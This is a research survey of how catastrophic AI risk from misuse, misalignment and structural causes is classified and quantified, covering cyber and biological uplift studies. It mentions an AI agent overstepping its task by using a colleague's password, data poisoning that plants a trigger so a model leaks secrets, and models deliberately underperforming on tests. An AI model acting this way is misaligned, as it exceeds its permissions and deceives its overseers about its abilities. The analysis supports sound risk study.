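# Comparing catastrophic AI risk from ordinary users, states and misaligned models

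## Misuse, misalignment and the kinds of actor

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. A lone person might use a chatbot to help make a poison, a government might use the same model to break into another country's power grid, or the model itself might do serious damage while pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Researchers usually call the first two cases misuse and the third misalignment. They don't agree on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), two laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses the word for threats to the survival of roughly a tenth of humanity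 or more.

Anyone trying to prevent such harm has limited money and staff to divide among these routes. A developer can assign engineers to build filters that block dangerous requests, to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that hold its abilities) from spies, or to look for unwanted aims inside the model. A foundation can fund biosecurity or alignment research. A government can hire more investigators, counter-intelligence officers or people to test models before release. Much of the work that addresses one route does little about the others. For example, filters on chemistry questions don't help once a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights and runs the model on its own machines, and protecting the weights from theft does little about a model that has harmful aims of its own.

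Dividing the effort therefore requires comparing the risks, which means sorting them into categories. Several sets of categories are in use, and a harm that counts as misuse in one can count as an accident in another.

### Sorting harms by cause

Paul Christiano, in the talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), separated what a system is trying to do from how well it does it. A misaligned model does not try to do what its operators want, while an incompetent one tries but fails because it is unreliable or understands people poorly. Misuse covers the remaining cases, in which the model does what someone hostile or reckless wants. Competence may well improve as models do, but Christiano expected alignment to remain a problem even in sophisticated systems. Someone planning ten years ahead would therefore discount incompetence more heavily than misalignment.

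In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the then-common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is too narrow. They use "misuse" to mean people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and "accident" to mean harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Accidents would therefore include both a self-driving car that misreads the road and a model that deceives its developer, although Christiano's split separates the two cases.

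They argued that these two categories miss structure, meaning the way a technology changes the incentives of people around it even when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one prominent (and still disputed) reading this helped to cause and widen the First World War, even though the railways worked as designed. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If better data collection and analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the other state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to a nuclear war in which no AI system took part.

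Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offered a test that is directly relevant to dividing effort, which is to ask whose behaviour would have to change for the risk to fall. For misuse, it is a malicious person's, and policy can target that person's motives or access. For an accident, it is an engineer's. A structural risk would stay about the same if any single party behaved better. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. CeSIA instead sorts risks by responsibility, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It puts harm from several AI systems interacting under misalignment, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe might well have considered it structural.

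Four terms describe most catastrophic AI risks. Misuse is harm that a person or organisation intentionally causes with an AI system. Misalignment is a model acting on aims or dispositions that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An accident is harm that results from error and that no person or model intended. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the incentives and pressures around a technology.

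### Grading the actors

Misuse can come from a bored teenager or a military intelligence service. Analysts therefore grade actors by skill, money, time and access, which determine what harms an actor can cause and which safeguards would stop them. For example, in an illustrative model by Anterola and colleagues, a developer that sells only to customers whose identities it has checked keeps out about 99% of the least skilled attackers but almost no state operators, who can pose as legitimate customers. The percentages are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that identity checks stop a smaller share of state operators than of unskilled attackers.

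One scale comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* dealt with attackers who want to steal a model. RAND consulted security and AI experts and combined funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class includes the capacities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reused the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to study how rivals might steal research ideas.

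| Class | Comparable workforce | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
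| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

A single scale hides large differences between actors. The insider in OC3 has far less money and skill than the criminal gang in the same category, but far more access. They share a category because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Budgets can also make states look weaker than they are because, as RAND points out, an agency that built its tools years ago pays only the small extra cost of using them again.

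Anterola and colleagues adapted RAND's structure, which classifies attackers who try to steal models, to grade people who use AI tools to harm third parties. Their attacker tiers run from AT1 to AT5. AT1 attackers phish for passwords and run off-the-shelf malware. AT2 covers email fraud against businesses and ransomware against small firms, and AT3 covers extortion of large companies. AT4 attackers chain together software flaws that nobody has patched yet, or get in through a supplier. AT5 attackers disrupt critical infrastructure or compromise systems on a national scale. The tiers do not line up with RAND's classes, and should not, because a gang too weak to steal a model from an AI company can still do plenty of damage with a subscription to its product.

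Planners often want a coarser division between small actors (ordinary users, individuals and small groups with modest money and skill) and well-resourced ones (states, state-backed teams, large companies and others with experts, money and time). This requires deciding where to put AT3, the middle tier. Anterola and colleagues spread an estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage, before any contribution from AI, across their tiers: $260 billion for AT1 and AT2 together, $150 billion for AT3, and $90 billion for AT4 and AT5. Small actors cause 82% of the damage if AT3 is counted among them, but the two groups are nearly level, at $260 billion and $240 billion, if AT3 is counted as well-resourced. Anterola and colleagues chose the shares to fit the total, so the figures show how the classification of AT3 changes the result but are not evidence about who does the most damage.

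### Units for the comparison

Risks from different actors are usually compared by expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all possible harms. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm attackers would have caused without AI.

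Uplift is how much using AI increases an actor's ability to cause harm. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a given cause and what would have happened without it. The two can differ. A curious student may gain a great deal of uplift and never hurt anyone. A state weapons laboratory with its own microbiologists may gain very little and carry out an attack it would have carried out anyway, in which case AI's counterfactual share of the deaths is close to zero.

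A developer's marginal risk is the risk its systems add to the risk from everyone else's. Its absolute risk is the risk there would be if all developers had models and practices like its own. Suppose that a widely available model with weak safeguards raises the yearly chance of some attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and that further models of the same kind add nothing because an attacker needs only one. If five companies already sell such models, a sixth company that starts selling one has a marginal risk of zero, but its absolute risk includes the full extra 2 in 1,000. All six can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though their models together have tripled the chance of an attack. OpenAI uses the idea of marginal risk in its safety framework.

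### Cases that fit more than one category

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, to finish a report by morning, and the agent uses a colleague's password to open a locked file. (AI agents overstepped their tasks in more serious ways in 2026.) The user wanted the report but not the break-in. If the agent had information that nobody would permit this and went ahead, it acted on a disposition its user would reject, which is misalignment. If it was trying to follow the user's wishes but misjudged them, the failure is incompetence under Christiano's distinction. If the user had hinted that any method would do, the case is closer to misuse. The agent's actions are the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the model was trying to do, which a log of its actions may not provide.

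Misalignment can also be deliberate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who might poison training data with doctored examples so that the finished model leaks a company's secrets when a trigger appears. The model is misaligned because its developer and users did not intend that disposition and would reject it. It is also a case of misuse, because a person wanted this result and used an AI system to get it. Similarly, a company executive who secretly trains a model to serve only the executive has produced a system that is aligned with one developer and misaligned with everyone else. Better control over training data would stop a saboteur but do nothing about aims that arise unprompted, whereas a reliable method for finding hidden aims would help in both cases.

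Honest mistakes look simpler, but investigation often shows that they are not. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first treated the death as an accident caused by brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reclassify the case from an accident to a structural problem, which calls for regulation and legal liability as well as better engineering.

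"Mistake" may be the wrong word for switching off a brake. One commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* read it as saying that this sort of negligent but unintended harm might account for most of the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future). Such harm would fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed that the word "accident" excuses people, since the Boeing 737 MAX disasters were accidents and people do blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. If negligence does account for most of the probability, a table with rows only for accident and misuse has no obvious row for the largest source of risk.

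In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace doubts that a bad outcome need reflect any one party's values. She imagines Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his firm thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys one, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles. Eventually the systems pour the universe's resources into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This outcome reflects the machines' strange values, which sounds like misalignment, but Bob and people like him chose it knowingly, which to Grace sounds like misuse. The legislators who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, to the detriment of the rest of the world, and that this is an ordinary way for an economy to go wrong. Calling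 Bob a misuser is debatable, since he accepts the harm without seeking it. If misuse requires intended harm, his case doesn't qualify and looks structural instead.

If cases like these account for a fair share of the expected harm, the rule for sorting them can determine which risk ranks first. In an invented example, 100 units of expected harm might include 34 from plain misuse, 26 from plain misalignment, 16 from agents that overstep a task, 14 from planted misalignment and 10 from honest mistakes.

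| Sorting rule | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted aims are misuse; overstepping is misalignment | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| Planted aims and overstepping are both misalignment | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| Planted aims are misuse; overstepping is an accident | 48 | 26 | 26 |

Misuse leads narrowly under one classification rule, trails badly under another and leads by a wide margin under a third, even though the underlying estimates are the same. Two experts who publish opposite rankings may therefore agree on every estimate. A planner can guard against this by choosing the rule before estimating anything and by listing ambiguous cases separately. For spending decisions, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is a decent guide, because it ties each harm to the behaviour that would have to change. Under this test, planted misalignment would fall to both the team that guards the training data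 and the team that inspects finished models. Counting the same harm twice is awkward in a chart whose shares must add up to 100%, but a budget can fund both teams.

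## How expected harm from misuse is calculated

Analysts usually write expected harm from misuse as a product of four numbers:

*Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success*

Suppose that 20 criminal gangs each attack 50 companies a year, that one attack in ten succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is then 20 × 50 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $10 million a year. AI could raise any of these four numbers by drawing in new gangs, letting each gang attack more companies, making each attack more likely to succeed, or helping gangs find richer victims. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, doubling one of them doubles the expected damage, and doubling all four raises it sixteenfold.

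The probability has to cover the same unit as the other figures in the calculation, such as one interaction or one year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a single interaction with an AI system rarely leads to harm, but the chance that at least one does so within a year builds up across all users and days. If a billion conversations a year each carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%. An analyst who mistook the one-in-a-billion figure for a yearly probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred million.

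### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step procedure for calculating the product. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and borrowed much of the procedure from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They tested it on cyberattacks but think it would also suit biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

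The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). Standard lists of all three give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. Murray and colleagues discard the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those with a historical record. They also look for scenarios in which AI would add skill or volume, or make something new possible.

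The second step is to break each scenario into the four factors, and to break the probability of success into the stages of the attack. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But they commit the analyst to particular routes, and real attackers may take others. An expert who estimates only the overall chance that a state team will get into a network can allow for routes that nobody listed. The compromise is to keep dividing the attack until an expert could plausibly estimate the probability of each stage.

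The third step uses historical rates, incident reports and expert review to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

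Estimating what AI adds is harder, because few recorded attacks show its effect. The fourth step is therefore to pick "key risk indicators", measurements of AI systems that can stand in for the missing data. Trials with human participants and exercises in which experts probe a model would be more informative, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The tasks in a suitable benchmark must resemble the relevant stage of the attack, and the best models must still fail many of them.

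In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into risk. For each factor, they consider about five tasks of rising difficulty and estimate what the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve (more than nine times in ten). Their estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, such as the probability that a criminal gang succeeds in writing a certain kind of malware. The experts follow a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the organisers combine the results. Each answer includes a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies in the range. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using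 language models as simulated experts.

The last step is to combine the estimates. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the probabilities are multiplied, each conditional on success at the earlier stages. Five stages at 0.8 each give an overall probability of 0.33. An AI system that made one of those stages certain would raise this only to 0.41, because the attacker could still fail at the other four. If either of two independent routes is enough, the overall probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so two routes at 0.3 each give 0.51.

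Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation, because multiplying best guesses would ignore the experts' uncertainty. The simulation draws a random value for every factor, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so if one person is pessimistic about several factors, those estimates are combined. The result is a range of possible values for yearly harm, which a regulator could use to find the chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion.

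### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine scenarios. It grades the attackers by RAND's five classes, from an OC1 amateur who sends fraudulent emails to an OC5 state unit that steals missile designs, and measures harm in dollars per year.

Even the baseline estimate, which does not yet include AI, involves a good deal of guesswork. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, it starts with an assumed 700 groups that carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by someone else. An estimated 10 of these groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40, have about ten members, target firms of this size, both steal and encrypt the data, and break in through a software flaw. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The central estimate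 is therefore 2,000 attempts a year, but the low ends of both ranges give 75 and the high ends give 20,000. Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range is still wide for a common crime with years of police and industry reports behind it.

The study compared three conditions. In the baseline, attackers have either no AI or AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. In the second, they have the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of BountyBench, which tests models on real software vulnerabilities. In the third, called saturation, they have AI that can solve essentially every task in both. By July 2026 leading models were close to this on Cybench, solving about 93% of it, which is why Anterola and colleagues rejected that benchmark as an indicator.

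AI at the October 2025 level raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and saturation raised it well beyond that. This proportion does not apply to cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected harm fell. This was partly because the estimators thought the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It was also partly a side effect of the statistics. For quantities with no natural maximum, the study used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. A best guess of 10 with limits of 1 and 100 has a mean of 23.5, while the same best guess with limits of 5 and 15 has a mean of 10. The estimators' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical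 than those in the baseline, which lowered the expected harm even where they saw little change in the attackers' abilities, so the fall is not good evidence that AI made spies less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues divided the credit for the increases among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. For example, if the number of actors doubled and the probability of success quadrupled, the probability of success would get two thirds of the credit. The leading factor varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. Amateur phishing gained the most from the AI of October 2025, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

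How far the results can be trusted depends on who supplied the estimates. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Simulated experts, built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the AI estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the overall increase in harm was more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help to set priorities.

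### Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway

Anterola and colleagues write the harm that AI adds with a shorter form of the same product, where *N* is the yearly number of attacks, *P* the probability of success and *h* the harm per success:

*Extra harm from AI = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)*

The calculation adds up expected harm over ten types of cyberattack and multiplies each part by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if any paying customer can use the model. It is 2 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers can use it, the factor is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for the most capable states.

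For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the equation gives $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if any customer can use it. Publishing the weights would double this to $135.8 billion, and restricting access to vetted users would cut it to about $0.3 billion. All the inputs specific to attack types and release conditions are Anterola and colleagues' own starting assumptions, which they expect better data to replace. The total also scales with the $500 billion baseline for yearly cybercrime damage. They took that figure from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

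Most of the extra harm comes from the two lowest attacker tiers, AT1 and AT2, which account for $49.65 billion. AT3 accounts for $18 billion, and AT4 and AT5 together for only $0.25 billion. These top two tiers cause 18% of the damage without AI, but less than 0.5% of the increase.

This result follows from how Anterola and colleagues applied the equation. They counted only additional attacks, and assumed that AI would bring newcomers to the top tiers, that most of these newcomers would fail, and that attackers already there would get no better. If AI also raised the success rate of existing AT4 and AT5 attackers by a fifth, their $90 billion of baseline damage would grow by $18 billion, as much as the entire AT3 increase. The calculation has no data on whether that would happen.

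### A worked comparison

A hypothetical example shows how such assumptions affect a ranking. Suppose 100 small groups each attempt a mass-casualty attack once a decade, and ten state programmes each release a weapon once in a thousand years. Suppose also that AI raises the small groups' probability of success tenfold and the states' by a fifth.

| | Small actors | States |
|---|---|---|
| Groups or programmes | 100 | 10 |
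| Attempts or releases each, per year | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Deaths per success | 1 million | 10 million |
| Probability of success without AI | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Probability of success with AI | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Increase due to AI | 9,000 | 10,000 |

With AI, total expected deaths from states are six times those from small actors. But AI adds nearly the same number of expected deaths for each, because it increases a tiny risk from small actors tenfold and a large risk from states by one-fifth.

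If the small groups' probability of success with AI were 0.002 instead of 0.001, their expected deaths would be 20,000 and their increase 19,000, almost twice that of states. A probability of 0.0011 would be enough for a tie. Deciding which group has the larger increase would therefore require an expert to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from 0.0011 for a kind of attack with almost no historical record.

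The estimate for states is more sensitive to the probability that a government uses such a weapon. If AI doubled that probability, perhaps by convincing governments that they could win a war, expected deaths from states would be 120,000 a year and the increase would be 70,000. A test of the model's knowledge of biology would not measure this effect.

To include a misaligned model in the comparison, suppose that it could cause an event that kills a billion people. All of the event's expected harm counts as an increase, since it could not happen without AI. That harm equals the states' increase of 10,000 deaths if the event's probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and their total of 60,000 if it is 6 in 100,000. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would be a million deaths a year, a hundred times the states' increase. Misalignment could therefore rank last or far ahead of the other risks, depending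 on a probability that nobody can look up in a historical record.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how engineers in other fields use estimates of this quality to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to a risk, then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. By that standard, the difference between 9,000 and 10,000 is negligible, but a hundredfold difference deserves attention unless the inputs are also uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

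### Where the calculation breaks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on the state of the art. Classical risk assessment developed around reactors and aircraft, where engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI fits this approach poorly because anyone can use it for almost anything.

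One weakness is that the factors depend on each other. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this link, which can bias the answer even when every average is right. In the worked example, 100 small groups have a success probability of 0.001. Suppose these are averages of two equally likely cases, one with 20 groups and a probability of 0.0002, the other with 180 groups and a probability of 0.0018. Multiplying the averages gives 10,000 expected deaths a year. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives 16,400, because the large number of groups and the high probability of success occur together.

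Errors can also be linked, because all the estimates of what AI adds start from test results. If a model can do more than its tests show, because the testers didn't draw out its full ability or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate is too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once analysts include it. Adding more scenarios would not help, since they would all contain the same error.

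The inputs are also mostly judgements, and two reasonable ways of estimating the same input can give very different results. Anterola and colleagues estimated the probability that an AT3 attacker takes over a company's network. Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack of this kind in six of ten trials, which suggests 0.60. Multiplying the stage-by-stage probabilities from the ransomware scenario gave 0.084, about a seventh as much. They used the higher figure and did not resolve the discrepancy. They put no numbers into the equation for biological attacks, because sophisticated attempts are so rare that none of its terms has a usable historical rate.

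Researchers can in principle check these judgements against events. Murray and colleagues predict that once AI saturates BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. But AI ability and criminal behaviour are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to attribute a rise to any one level of ability. Judgements about catastrophic attacks are even harder to check, because the most likely outcome in any year is no attack, whether the true yearly probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

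Scenarios that nobody models count as zero in the total. The cyber study covers nine scenarios and gives no figure for total cyber risk. Its preference for attacks with a historical record is defensible over a twelve-month horizon, but it tends to exclude new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a worm it designed itself. Leaving scenarios out also skews comparisons between categories. If analysts build twenty scenarios for criminals and two for states, the total for criminals will look larger partly because analysts spent longer on it. Experts who give a range around an average also tend to leave out rare attacks that would cause enormous damage.

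Finally, the calculations mostly assume that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues model how attackers use AI but not how their victims respond, because they think attackers adopt new tools faster. They also assume that attackers get full use of the model, as they would if its safeguards failed. Adding a fifth factor, the probability of getting such access, could correct for this. If safeguards stopped half of small actors and no states, this factor would halve small actors' expected use of the model without changing that of states.

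Better defences could change the order too. Anterola and colleagues tried assuming that defensive AI cancels part of the extra harm from AT1 and AT2 attackers, whose phishing and common malware they consider the easiest attacks to filter automatically. If it cancels three quarters, the total falls from $67.9 billion to about $30.7 billion, and the lowest two tiers add about $12 billion, less than the $18 billion from AT3. AT3 overtakes them when defenders cancel about 64% of their extra harm. Predicting which attackers will gain most from AI therefore also requires a forecast of how quickly companies will improve their email filters.

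## Ordinary users and small groups

Most of the harm that ordinary users and small groups do comes from small incidents. Anterola and colleagues expect the least skilled attackers to account for most of the cyber damage that AI adds, but it would consist of many frauds and malware infections, none of them catastrophic by itself. To kill thousands of people, one person or a handful would need a weapon that keeps spreading after its release, so research on this group concentrates on infectious disease. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential. The company thinks chemical weapons are less likely to do harm on that scale, because attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks and risk detection each time.

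### Skill and motive

Few people have both the will and the skill to kill on a large scale, and the case for worrying about small actors is that AI could change this. Terrorists and mass shooters usually know little biology, and hardly any microbiologists want to hurt anyone. Training probably helps keep the skill from people who would misuse it, since a doctorate takes years of patience and surrounds a person with colleagues who might notice something wrong. An AI system that coached beginners through expert work would let them bypass that training. In the product formula, it would raise both the number of capable actors and their probability of success.

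*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates how many people this could affect. It deals with "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and could afford the equipment, as could about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and about 200 million others. Even a small improvement in what people with less training can do could therefore outweigh a big improvement among the experts.

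One objection is that lack of skill may not be what stops most violent people. Someone who wants to kill strangers can usually get a knife, a car or a gun, none of which requires knowledge of virology. Most would-be bioterrorists would also give up. In a survey that Righetti used, the median estimates were that about 35% of those acting alone would keep trying for three months and about 5% for a year. AI could help them by shortening the work, but good advice about later stages would not help those who quit before reaching them.

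Occasionally, one person has both the skill and the motive for such an attack. American investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, of posting the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. As an expert, he would have needed little help from a chatbot. The argument about AI concerns people who share his alleged intentions but lack his training.

### Aum Shinrikyo

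The best-known historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to chemical weapons.

A lack of money did not hold Aum back. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. The $60 million is six times the budget RAND gives for an OC4 operation, the class that includes many state-sponsored groups. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, so a group that cared only about the death toll would have had good reason to avoid biological weapons.

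Aum therefore supports the first half of the skill-and-motive argument. The group had the will, the money and several trained scientists, and its biological weapons programme still failed. Whether AI would have changed the result depends on why it failed. If the scientists misunderstood something a knowledgeable adviser could have spotted, a good model might have rescued the project. If the cause was clumsy laboratory work or a chaotic organisation, a model's advice would have helped less. A lone attacker would also have far less money and no colleagues, so a model would have to make up for those as well as for missing knowledge.

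There are too few historical cases to turn this into a probability. Even if ten groups like Aum had tried and all had failed, the chance of success could still be one in four, because at those odds ten straight failures would happen about 6% of the time. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments in which novices attempt parts of the work with and without AI.

### Trials on paper

Planning is the easiest part to test. In Anthropic's trial of its model Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Plans written with Claude scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those written without it.

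That is an improvement of 2.53 times, below Anthropic's 2.8 times threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. But 2.8 times the control score is 70%, and the 63% score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the trial could not reliably show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The improvement with an older, weaker model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times.

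Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. This makes the ratio hard to interpret as risk, since a plan that scores 63% and contains one fatal mistake is about as likely to work as one that scores 25% and contains three. The higher score could still matter if it meant that the participant was closer to a workable plan and could fix the remaining errors over the following months, but a two-day trial can't test that.

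Scale Labs, the research arm of an AI data company, ran a broader test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and on several sets they beat trained experts. The study had only 47 participants from technical backgrounds, who did the programming tasks, and ten from the humanities and social sciences, who did the written ones. Still, it suggests that a person with no biology degree can now get expert-level answers to many written questions.

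### A trial in the laboratory

AI models' written answers would be a good guide to risk if they translated into success in the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, then tested whether models this capable could make beginners competent at laboratory work.

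Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five standard laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of the process of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

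Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps in the procedures.

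Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped a little on a typical task, though they may not have helped at all, and they are unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

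The trial was worse at detecting effects on the complete sequence because so few people finished it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded without AI that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The range for the core sequence runs up to 2.62 times the control group's rate, or about 17%, which would be almost 11 more successes per hundred novices. That is slightly more than the increase of ten percentage points that Righetti treats as a danger sign, although his threshold refers to a more demanding procedure over three months. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI gives novices no dangerous help.

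### Bad hands or bad advice

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and struggle to put into words, is a popular explanation for why models that beat experts on paper did so little for beginners. The trial offers some support for this, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone's hands, as more helpful than any single AI model. But of the core tasks, novices did best at growing cells, even without AI, though Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

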